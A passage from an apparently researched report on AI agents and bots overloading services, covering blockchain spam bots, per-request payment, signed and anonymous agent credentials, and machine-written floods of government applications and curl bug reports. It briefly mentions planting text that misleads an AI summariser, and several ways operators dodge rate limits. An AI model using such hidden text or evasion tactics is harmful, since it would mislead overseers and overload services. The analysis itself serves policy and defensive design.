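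Flashbots also had trouble telling which bots on Base belonged to the same operator. The bots looked like many separate competitors when grouped by the programs they used, because their operators were rotating programs. But the operators kept sending the profits to the same addresses, and when Flashbots grouped the bots by those addresses, two operators accounted for more than 80 percent of the spam.

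### When a price deters bots

A bot keeps trying as long as the average gain from an attempt exceeds its cost. If it needs 350 attempts to win 12 cents, it breaks even when each attempt costs about 0.03 cents. A minimum fee of 0.1 cents per attempt would turn the 12-cent win into a 23-cent loss, and an ordinary user would hardly notice the fee.

Base provides good evidence that this works. It introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it in steps. Category Labs found that the bots' share of gas fell from around 26 percent to below 9 percent over the following months, while other use held steady or grew. An earlier attempt to reduce bot use by cutting capacity was much less precise. Over the next 30 days, the bots' use fell by 34 percent and everyone else's by 24 percent.

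By the same arithmetic, a small fee fails when the prize is large enough. If a collectible is worth $1,000 more than its fixed price and each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, bots can make a million attempts between them before the fees equal the profit. Doubling the fee halves that number, but half a million requests in a few seconds could still overwhelm a service. And if senders pay only for transactions that get into a block, as on Solana, the fee doesn't limit the attempts that leaders drop. Selling the item by auction removes more of the incentive to flood the service than charging for each attempt does.

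Flashbots feared that bots would keep absorbing new capacity and so limit how far blockchains could grow. In Category Labs' less pessimistic model, the bots' share levels off if capacity and demand grow together. If capacity grows faster than demand, an increasing share of each addition goes to bots, so network designers can leave out the last additions with little effect on users. Validators may not welcome this, because bots pay fees too and, in the model, never reduce validators' revenue.

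The strongest argument for pricing services used by agents is that the provider doesn't need to know who owns which agents. An owner with 91 agents pays 91 times as much as an owner with one, if each agent makes the same requests. If 100 companies colluded to use their full allowances at noon, the rising price would lead some of them to wait, even if no one detected the agreement. Pricing also helps separate urgent requests from those that can wait until evening, because an agent that can claim urgency for free has every reason to do so.

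But a price reflects what people can pay as well as how much they need something. A trading firm may bid $5 to save a second when a student can't afford five cents to meet a deadline. Floyd and Allman raised a similar objection to Briscoe's plan for the internet, and it is stronger for a public office or a free encyclopedia, which exist to serve people regardless of wealth. A changing price may also create new crowds, because many agents that run on the same model and wait for the same price could all return the moment it falls.

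### Payment per request

Web services can already charge agents in this way. Under x402, a standard launched in May 2025, an agent requests a resource and the server replies with status code 402 (Payment Required) and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation, and an intermediary checks the authorisation and settles the payment on a blockchain. The server sets the price for each request, so a busy server could raise its price, much as Ethereum raises its base fee.

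Agents don't use x402 much yet. Hodge (2026), of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, traced about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments over x402 since its launch, an average of 26 cents each, in *Who's Actually Paying?*. Removing self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in well over a year. Visa adjusted the totals differently and got $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions.

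The range is wide because a scheduled script and an agent leave identical payment records. Hodge assumed that agents pay varying amounts, so an agent that buys the same service every hour would count as a script. Even allowing for that, the sums are too small to show how a price would affect a service that agents were overloading.

The first request under x402 is free because the server has to answer it with a price. A flood of agents that never pay can therefore exhaust the server, much as bots on Solana in 2024 filled the connections before leaders could read the fees. A service that charges per request still needs a way to reject unpaid requests using few resources.

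Charging for each page would deter scrapers far more than Anubis's puzzles do. If the scraper that visited LWN made two requests from each of 1.3 million addresses, a charge of a tenth of a cent per page would have cost its operator $2,600, compared with about 60 cents for solving the puzzles. Spreading the requests over more addresses would not have reduced the charge. A person who read 100 articles a month would owe only ten cents but would need a way to pay it, and many readers would probably leave rather than set one up. To charge programs but let people read for free, LWN would have to tell the two apart.

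## Signed agents and anonymous credentials

A site that wants to limit programs without burdening its readers needs a better basis for its limits than network addresses. Engineers have proposed two kinds of proof that an agent could attach to a request. A signature shows which operator (the company or person running the agent) sent the request. An anonymous credential shows that the sender has some of its allowance left, without revealing who the sender is.

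### Signing a request

In October 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the group's main proposal. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

The method uses a pair of keys. The operator signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose a company that owns the domain agent.example runs a shopping agent:

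1. The company publishes its public key in a file at a standard location on agent.example.
2. When the agent wants a page from shop.example, its software signs a short text with the private key. The text contains the shop's domain, the company's own domain, the time, and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends its request with three extra headers, which hold the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address agent.example.
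4. The shop's server fetches the key file from agent.example, unless it already has a copy.
5. The server checks the signature. If it is valid and has not expired, the server counts the request against agent.example.

A scraper that copies another bot's name still can't produce its signature. A bot's operator can also change network addresses or replace its keys without losing its identity, because the site counts requests by the address of the key file. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would also have operators publish each agent's purpose and expected request rate.

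Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it. A signature that covers only a shop's domain is valid for every page on that domain until it expires, so a thief could use up the operator's allowance. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let operators sign the page's address as well.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at a certain address. It doesn't show who controls that address, whether the agent will behave well, or how many other addresses its owner has. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

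New identities can be nearly free, because the draft lets an operator put key files at any number of addresses on one domain, and each address counts as a separate identity. A site could count by domain instead, but then unrelated customers of a hosting company might share one allowance. Honest operators will create multiple identities too, because Meunier and Major advise anyone who wants to tell two agents apart to give each its own keys and key file. A throttle that counts by key file would give an operator with two such agents two allowances.

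The opposite problem arises when many people use one company's agent. The working group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), covers proving which agent made a request but not which person it acts for. If 50,000 people use the same agent and a site allows its operator 10,000 requests an hour, each person gets one request every five hours on average. Wikimedia's higher limits for identified clients led to a similar problem for a program that many researchers share.

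Checking signatures can overload a server. The server has to fetch a key file from the address given in the request, and an attacker can give addresses that never respond. If 1,000 such requests arrive each second and the server waits five seconds for each file, it has 5,000 fetches open at any moment. Meunier and Major recommend time limits, merging simultaneous fetches of the same file, and caching failed fetches for up to five minutes.

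If an outage makes an operator's key file unreachable, any site whose copy has expired can't confirm requests from that operator's agents. Thousands of well-behaved agents could then drop to the limit for unidentified clients at the same time, and their retries would add to the load.

### Tokens that don't identify the client

Signing suits large crawlers, whose operators often want sites to recognise them, but it suits people much less because a site could use a stable identity to track everything they read. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) therefore recommends anonymous credentials for people and for the assistants that act for them.

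The existing standard is Privacy Pass. An issuer, or a separate party that the issuer trusts, checks something about a client, such as whether it has solved a puzzle. The issuer then gives the client tokens, and the client redeems one each time a site asks for proof. The tokens are unlinkable, which means nobody can match a redeemed token to the client that received it or to other tokens the same client redeemed.

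Suppose the issuer allows each client 100 requests a day. Every morning it checks that the client hasn't already collected that day's tokens, then signs 100 new ones. A token is a random number with the issuer's signature on it. If the issuer saw the number while signing, it could recognise the token later, so the client disguises the number first.

One version does this with RSA, a common signature method. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a public number n. The issuer has a public exponent e and a secret exponent d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then d gives back the original. To get a signature on its token number m, the client picks a random factor r and sends

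m × rᵉ

The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r. The client divides by r to get mᵈ, the issuer's signature on m.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the calculation also works with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. Suppose the client picks the token number m = 5 and the factor r = 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ mod 33 and returns the result, 28, which the client divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that 14³ mod 33 is 5, the token number. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and a different token number with a different factor could have produced the same 7.

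When the client spends the token, the site checks the signature and looks for the token's number in its list of spent tokens. A copied token fails because its number is already on the list. After 100 requests the client has no tokens left until the next morning, but the site can't tell whether those 100 requests came from one client or from 100.

Simple tokens have practical drawbacks. As Cloudflare points out, if a client starts using too many resources after a few visits, nobody can cancel its remaining tokens. The client also needs a separate token for every request, so making 100 requests a day to each of 50 sites would take 5,000 tokens a day.

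### One credential for many requests

Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, replaced the pile of tokens with a single credential (ARC) that a client can use a fixed number of times. The client has a secret number k. In the example, it gives each request a number i from 0 to 99 that it hasn't used that day, and calculates a tag

t = H/(k + i)

Here H is an elliptic-curve point that depends on the site and the day, and the division follows the rules for such points. The client also proves that its credential is valid and that i is in the permitted range, without revealing k or i. The site receives 100 tags that look unrelated. For a 101st request, the client would have to reuse a value of i, which would produce a tag the site had already received.

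The tags look unrelated only because ordinary computers can't work backwards from t to k + i. A quantum computer could, according to slides from an IETF (2026) meeting. The recovered values for one client would all lie within 100 of each other in an enormous range, so anyone who had stored the tags could group them by client, perhaps years later. The Privacy Pass working group could not find an attractive version without this weakness. On July 22, 2026, it stopped work on ARC, including *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

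A different design, the anonymous credit token, holds a balance of credits. Under the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), a client with 100 credits, for example, spends one and gets back a new credential with 99. The site can't link the new credential to the old one.

A daily allowance also doesn't limit when clients send their requests. Suppose 10,000 clients each have 100 requests a day at a server that can handle 100 a second. Their combined million requests are less than 12 percent of what the server can process in a day. But if every allowance renews at midnight and the agents use theirs at once, the server will take almost three hours to clear the queue. Allowing four requests an hour instead would reduce the largest burst to 40,000, which the server could clear in less than seven minutes, but an agent that needed 20 pages for one task would have to spread its requests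 over five hours.

### Registering once for many sites

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies such credentials to agents. An agent first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks whatever its published policy requires and gives the agent a signed endorsement. When the agent visits a new site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds an endorsement from an anchor the site accepts, without revealing anything else.

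The agent also sends a code calculated from its endorsement, the site's domain and the current period, such as a day. The code stays the same at one site throughout the period, so the site can refuse to issue a second credential for the same endorsement. The code differs between sites, so they can't compare codes to track the agent. The site then issues a credential valid for, say, 100 requests. The proof takes a lot of computing, so the agent makes it only once per site and period. For each request it uses the credential, which takes less computing.

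Rescorla and Barnes based their April version on ARC. In July they switched to anonymous credit tokens within a new design, which Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) describe in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. Under MoLE, a site can raise or lower a client's allowance based on the client's behaviour, still without linking the client's visits.

The limit applies to each endorsement, so an owner with 91 endorsements gets 9,100 requests a day. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot could collect several endorsements if registration is cheap and standards are low. Owners can also lend their credentials. Suppose one owner needs only a weather site and another needs only a map site. If they swap the credentials they don't need, each gets 200 requests a day at the site it needs.

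Anonymity makes both tactics harder to detect. When Anthropic looked for linked Claude accounts, it could examine each account's payments and history, but a site that accepts anonymous credentials has no such records. The site can't use the credentials to block a single badly behaved agent or to audit what that agent did. Network addresses may still provide clues, unless the agent's owner rents residential proxies.

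### What an anchor could check

Both proposals rely on the kind of trusted authority that Douceur thought an open system needed. For signatures, that authority is mainly the domain name system, where anyone can cheaply buy as many names as they like. For anonymous credentials, it is the anchor, so the value of an allowance depends on what the anchor checks.

| Basis for registration | How an owner could get more identities | Who might lose access |
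|---|---|---|
| A device its manufacturer vouches for | Buy or rent more devices | People with older or home-built devices |
| A payment | Pay again | People with little money or no suitable way to pay |
| Account history | Buy old accounts or prepare new ones early | Newcomers |
| Being a unique person | Pay other people to register | People without documents, or who refuse a biometric scan |

Payment is the easiest of these to analyse. Rescorla and Barnes mention $100 as a possible fee. A scraper that wanted 2.6 million pages in a day, as in the LWN example, would need 26,000 endorsements at 100 requests apiece, which would cost $2.6 million, compared with 60 cents to solve Anubis's puzzles. But an endorsement works at any number of sites. If the endorsements lasted a year and the scraper used them at 1,000 sites every day, the cost would be about $7 per site per day, while a student with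 one agent would still have to pay $100.

A check on devices would stop an owner who runs thousands of agents on one rented server, until the owner obtained thousands of devices. Because account history takes time to build, requiring it would hinder a sudden flood, but it would do little to stop a company that opens accounts a year early.

Requiring proof of being a unique person probably best addresses the problem of one owner with many agents, because an owner can't create more people. Anyone could run 91 agents, but they would all share one allowance. The owner could still recruit people to register on its behalf, as some resellers of Claude already do to pass identity checks. Proof of personhood is also the most intrusive check, and it fits companies poorly. A firm with 20 employees and 500 legitimate agents would need some other way to show how much capacity it should get.

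### Open access and gatekeepers

Site owners want better ways to identify clients because the ones they have work badly. According to the IETF announcement of MoLE's mailing list, CAPTCHAs, fingerprinting and asking people for ID all have significant downsides. Fingerprinting, which recognises a client by details of its software and hardware, also lets sites track people. Cloudflare warns that if sites can't control their load, more of them will require an account to read anything.

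Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes the opposing case in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, which Techdirt republished in June 2026. Noble accepts that AI bots can knock sites offline and calls protection against overly aggressive bots a positive goal, but objects that a site able to identify every bot could also block "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid". If sites accepted only approved bots, they could charge for approval, which would shut out researchers, archivists and startups that can't afford it.

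The EFF advises bot operators to provide a name, a purpose and contact details, and to follow each site's crawling instructions. It advises sites to cache pages, to store them in a form that needs no database work, and to throttle bots selectively, though it concedes that throttling gets difficult when a scraper uses many addresses. These measures are worth trying first because they exclude nobody, but they may not be enough for sites with as many rarely read pages as Savannah.

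Noble's concern seems well founded, since a signature that lets a site throttle one operator also lets it ban that operator for any reason. Meunier and Major write that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, but they leave the decision to each site. With anonymous credentials, a site couldn't single out one journalist's agent, but it could still refuse everyone registered with the anchor that journalists use.

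The number of anchors is another difficulty. Agents need a small set of credentials that work almost everywhere, which Rescorla and Barnes note is simplest with only a few anchors. They doubt that a small site could be its own anchor, because bots wouldn't bother to register there, but they think a company that hosts many sites could. Cloudflare is an obvious candidate because of its size. It also sells bot management, and Meunier co-wrote both the signing draft and MoLE.

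Cloudflare argues that no single gatekeeper should control who can take part. Its test is whether anyone in the world could build their own device and browser, run any operating system, and still use the web. If approval from certain manufacturers becomes the only workable proof, Cloudflare writes, "we should stop." It admits that nobody yet fully knows how to build such an open system. Under its charter, the Web Bot Auth group is also supposed to address the effects on openness and avoid bottlenecks, but the charter doesn't bind the sites that later use the standard.

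Many anchors would spread this power but weaken anonymity. If 100,000 agents register with one anchor, a request could come from any of them. If they divide evenly among 1,000 anchors, a site that learns which anchor endorsed the sender can narrow the sender down to 100 agents. *MoLE Protocols* (2026) describes how a client can prove that some trusted anchor endorsed it without revealing which one. The site then has to give clients of all those anchors the same limit, and if one anchor hands out endorsements carelessly, the site can't tell which anchor to drop.

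### Adoption by late 2026

Standards work is running late. The IETF group's charter set April 2026 as the date for sending the signing method for approval, but the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on September 1. Rescorla and two others had objected at a meeting in November 2025 and asked the group to define the problem first (IETF, 2025). The group's July 2026 agenda allotted 40 minutes each to the signed and anonymous proposals (IETF, 2026).

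Some large companies have adopted request signing before the standard is finished. Cloudflare reported in April that OpenAI, Google, AWS and Cloudflare itself were signing requests from their platforms. An online explainer, *web-bot-auth*, describes OpenAI as signing requests from its Operator agent, but Google as still experimenting. It lists Cloudflare, AWS's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel as checking signatures. Sites that use these services could benefit without writing their own software, but there are no figures for how many act on the results.

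Privacy Pass operates at a much larger scale, with billions of tokens a day across Cloudflare's network. Most of them serve privacy relays, which hide people's network addresses from the sites they visit, so this scale is weak evidence of how well the method would limit agents. MoLE and Anonymous Bot Authentication are early drafts that no IETF group has adopted. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft has not had significant security analysis. They also noticed that the code MoLE used to prevent repeat registration did not seem to include the site's identity. That omission might stop an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

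Neither Cloudflare's article nor the drafts report any measurements of the effect on load. Signing alone would probably do little for a site like LWN. If the site received 360 requests a second from a scraper, 10 from readers and 40 from signed agents, refusing every signed request would cut the load by only about a tenth. The site would still have to pick out the readers' 10 requests from the 370 unsigned ones.

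## Public services flooded by machine-written applications

Unlike a website, which can turn away requests it can't handle, a court or benefits office usually has to answer them, because the people who sent them may have a right to a decision. Language models have made it much easier to use up the time of the trained staff these services depend on.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) named the problem. Agentic flooding occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a government service. The paper defines agents broadly enough to include a chatbot that can search the web. In almost all of its cases, a model wrote the text and a person did the rest. Agents may soon file the paperwork too. A writer for Computer Weekly estimated that an agent could write and submit an appeal against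 a council tax band for about 12 pence.

### When the limit is staff time

Suppose an office has ten caseworkers who each work seven hours a day, and it receives 60 applications a day that take an hour each, which leaves ten hours to spare. If the applications become longer and take an hour and a half each, the office needs 90 hours a day and has only 70. After a year of 220 working days, the backlog would be 4,400 hours, or about 63 days' work for the whole office. Three more caseworkers would stop the backlog growing, but recruiting and training them takes longer than the few minutes a company needs to rent more servers.

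Neither rate limits nor proof that each applicant is a unique person would help this office if every application came from a different person with an honest claim.

Refusing requests early, as an overloaded server does, is also much more harmful in public services, where a dropped benefits claim can leave a family unable to pay its rent. Some of the new demand may come from people who were always entitled to help but found the forms too difficult. Governments have sometimes relied on that difficulty. According to Schmitz and colleagues, for example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the number of past claimants.

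### How strong the evidence is

Schmitz and colleagues searched for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government. They used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that might be affected, then used further model calls to research and review the candidates. Schmitz checked the results. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make applying easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that linked the change to AI. 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions.

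| Feature | Cases | Share of the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials linked the change to AI | 58 | 69% |
| Only outside sources did | 26 | 31% |
| Yearly volume figures available | 25 | 30% |
| More requests | 50 | 60% |
| Longer or more complex requests | 76 | 90% |
| Both | 42 | 50% |

The evidence that AI has made applications more complex is stronger than the evidence that it has increased their number. Staff can often recognise machine-written text, but a rise in applications can have many other causes, such as a new law or a recession. Some of the volume figures began rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that most of the 84 cases were roughly flat until 2022 and then climbed, but only 25 of them have figures, which is too few to establish a trend for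 most cases.

Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, though they argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But they kept only cases in which somebody had blamed AI, and officials who read the same news may settle on the same explanation, so their mistakes may not be independent. At the same time, the method probably misses many real cases, because an application that an agent submits through a structured form looks like a person's.

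### Which services are most exposed

Their risk matrix lists 13 factors. Five concern how likely a flood is: what agents can do, how many people can use them, how easily agents can use the service's website, how much effort an application used to take, and how much an applicant stands to gain. The other eight concern severity. They include how efficiently the service works, how much effort the law requires for each case, and whether the budget assumes that many eligible people won't apply.

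Schmitz and colleagues expect the highest risk in services that offer money and have complicated applications, such as courts and tax offices. The difficulty of applying used to hold down demand, and an AI model removes much of that difficulty. This is a reasonable hypothesis based on their more severe cases, but they did not score the 84 cases on the matrix or test whether its factors predict floods.

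### Germany's social courts

German social courts settle disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, and benefit claimants can sue there without paying court fees. Schmitz and colleagues cite courts that largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025, and they also cite filings of more than 4,000 pages. Increases elsewhere were smaller. The figures for Berlin and Brandenburg in the table below come from the region's appeals court (Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, 2026). The jobcentre figures come from advice groups and a lawyers' association quoted by Sell (2026) in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*.

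| Cases | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin social court | about 20,600 (2024) | about 23,800 (2025) | +15.6% |
| Brandenburg's social courts | 9,888 (2024) | 10,758 (2025) | +9% |
| Objections to jobcentre decisions | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | +31% |
| Lawsuits against jobcentres | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | +19% |
| Emergency proceedings against jobcentres | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | +125% |

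In an emergency proceeding, an applicant who can't wait for the main case asks the court for a provisional ruling. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president attributed a jump in these cases largely to claimants' use of AI. But Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people rarely label AI-written filings, so judges have to rely on experience to recognize them. They suspect AI most often in cases about basic income support, especially when the claimant has no lawyer.

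Another explanation, from the advice groups, is that jobcentres have become harsher. That would also fit the figures, because people who have lost all their income need an emergency ruling most. Both causes may contribute, since a chatbot makes it easier to challenge a harsh decision.

Whether the extra claims have merit matters a great deal. In 2025, about a third of lawsuits against jobcentres succeeded at least in part. If 100 lawsuits with 33 successes become 119, there will be 39 successes if the new ones are as strong as the old, but still only 33 if the new ones are all hopeless. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improved claimants' chances, and in Rath's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of Germany's Federal Social Court complained of AI-written filings that achieve nothing. Success rates for 2026 would be better evidence than either.

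### Long complaints and many short ones

In Britain, the length of submissions seems to be a bigger problem than their number. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Guardian, cites an organisation of local government lawyers that found most complaints had grown to ten times their former length. The longest known complaint was about 200 pages. Some complaints cite foreign rulings that don't apply in Britain, but staff still have to work out whether they contain a genuine complaint. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5 percent above its previous peak.

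Large numbers of short messages can be a burden too. When a go-kart track risked losing its lease, its supporters used AI to help write 3,682 submissions to the council, according to RadicalxChange's *building the canals before the flood*. The track's operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. That seems exaggerated, since the submissions averaged 94 words and a person reading 200 words a minute would finish in about 29 hours, though recording and answering them would take longer. The supporters acted together, but each was entitled to comment, so the council had no rule to enforce against them.

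### The curl project's bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data, and its makers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations. A small team handles reports of security flaws. From 2019 it paid rewards for them, which brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. More than 15 percent of reports used to be correct, but in 2025 that fell below 5 percent as people sent in plausible nonsense written by language models.

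Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, first asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, LWN reported. Banning submitters failed because they could open new accounts the next day. Stenberg then ended the rewards for reports on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for what he called "made up lies". On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he rejected charging a fee to submit reports because payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would keep out some people with real findings.

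Taking away the reward got rid of the bad reports, but the team still received more good ones than it could handle. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent were confirmed vulnerabilities (daniel.haxx.se, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Fewer than 5 percent had been confirmed in 2025, so the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities had risen at least sixfold. Each one needs a fix and a public warning.

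The team then closed the reporting channel for all of July, except to customers with paid support contracts. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the relief this brought and reports no known harm, though Stenberg expected that some reports had only been delayed until August. In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. If the researcher had found it in early July, the report would have had to wait a month.

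Stenberg's team also considered dismissing minor vulnerabilities but decided against it because somebody else could still register them in the public database of security flaws. Since October 26, the team has handled them in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. Stenberg acknowledges on daniel.haxx.se that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

A court has fewer ways than curl to limit submissions. It offers no reward that it could withdraw, and it can't close for July to everyone who hasn't paid.

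### What governments can do

Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses into reducing demand and adding capacity. Governments had responded in 56 percent of the cases, mostly with small measures.

| Response | Examples | Cases | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make applying harder | Fees, appointments in person, limits per person | 14 | Keeps out people with little money or skill |
| Make success worth less | Lower benefits, narrower eligibility | not given | Usually needs new legislation |
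| Redesign the service | Structured forms, identity checks, automatic payments | 13 | Can take years |
| Process requests with AI | Sorting, summaries, draft replies | 21 | Legal limits and errors |

They think these measures will probably stop most flooding and don't expect services to collapse. They worry more about which measures governments will choose, because fees and other barriers are the quickest to introduce and often make access less equal. In a crisis, an unprepared government may have no other option.

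Three months after the paper appeared, Germany was moving in that direction. The states' justice ministers called for measures against AI-written emergency applications, possibly including a "protective fee", taz reported on November 20. According to *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026), they are considering the fee specifically for AI-written applications. Courts would then have to identify these applications, and curl's experience suggests that asking applicants whether they used AI would not stay reliable for long.

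### Whether the optimism holds

Duisburg's 2025 figures support the view that services can cope. Despite the surge, the backlog rose by only 4.4 percent, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. However, if that average includes emergency proceedings, which courts decide quickly, an increase in those proceedings would lower it even if other cases took just as long. The national rise in 2026 is larger, so it will be a harder test of whether services can cope.

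The evidence that the remedies work is weaker. Schmitz and colleagues write that responses so far appear effective, but they did not measure the results. They cite the return of fees for information requests in Australia as an example, though elsewhere in the paper they say this is only under consideration. They also rely on earlier surges, such as mass comments on proposed regulations. An agency can answer thousands of similar comments together, but a court has to decide each claim.

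Barriers also do little to reduce the length of requests. In 34 of the 84 cases, requests became more complex but not more numerous, so a fee or a limit per person would not address the main problem. The word limits and fixed templates that some British public bodies have introduced suit these cases better. They are free for applicants, but may leave too little room to explain complicated circumstances.

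A high enough fee would certainly reduce applications, but it would also stop some people with worthwhile claims who can't afford it. Small fees deter trading bots because a bot may need hundreds of attempts for one success, whereas a person usually has one dispute. A €600 claim with a one in three chance of success is worth €200 on average, so a €30 fee won't deter anyone who has €30 to spare, but it will stop a person whose benefits have just been cut off. The fee would also discourage someone with a 2 percent chance, whose claim is worth €12 on average, but only if that person knows the claim is weak, and a chatbot may have told them it was strong.

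Judges also disagree about barriers. The social-law group of Neue Richter*innenvereinigung (2026), a German judges' association, proposed an assisted digital service to help people file properly. This could make filings shorter and more accurate without turning anyone away.

The association's family-law group wants courts to be able to ask for payment in advance, including for applications that repeat earlier ones (Reeßing, 2026, *Den Rechtsstaat nicht nur KI-fähig, sondern auch KI-fest machen!*). A fee for repeats seems easier to justify than a general one, because it leaves the first application free.

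### Letting machines read the applications

AI could add capacity much faster than recruitment. Wiltshire Council is considering using it to summarise long e-mails and draft first replies. If a case takes 40 minutes to read and 20 to decide, and a summary cuts the reading to ten minutes, each caseworker can handle twice as many cases. Even if reading took no time, the 20 minutes of deciding would limit each caseworker to three times as many. In German courts, that limit has a legal basis. The president of the Ingolstadt regional court, quoted by Bayerische Staatszeitung, said the constitution rules out replacing a judge's decision with AI.

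Offices that don't face this restriction could automate the decision as well, but mistakes would lead to appeals. People lodged about half a million objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025. Between a quarter and a third of completed objections succeeded, about half of them because the office had made an error or omission. At those rates, roughly 64,000 to 85,000 objections a year result from such mistakes. A system that made decisions faster but less accurately would increase that number, and claimants with chatbots would be more likely to notice the mistakes and object.

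A summary can also miss the one valid point in a 200-page complaint, and the complainant may never learn why the office ignored that point. An applicant could plant text that misleads the model or wastes computation, as hidden puzzles did in the OverThink experiments.

The same figures suggest that making fewer wrong decisions would help, without requiring any barrier. TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services*, which Schmitz helped to write, suggests eliminating some applications by paying certain benefits automatically to everyone who qualifies. That removes the paperwork for claimants and staff, but the government then also has to pay the people who previously never applied.
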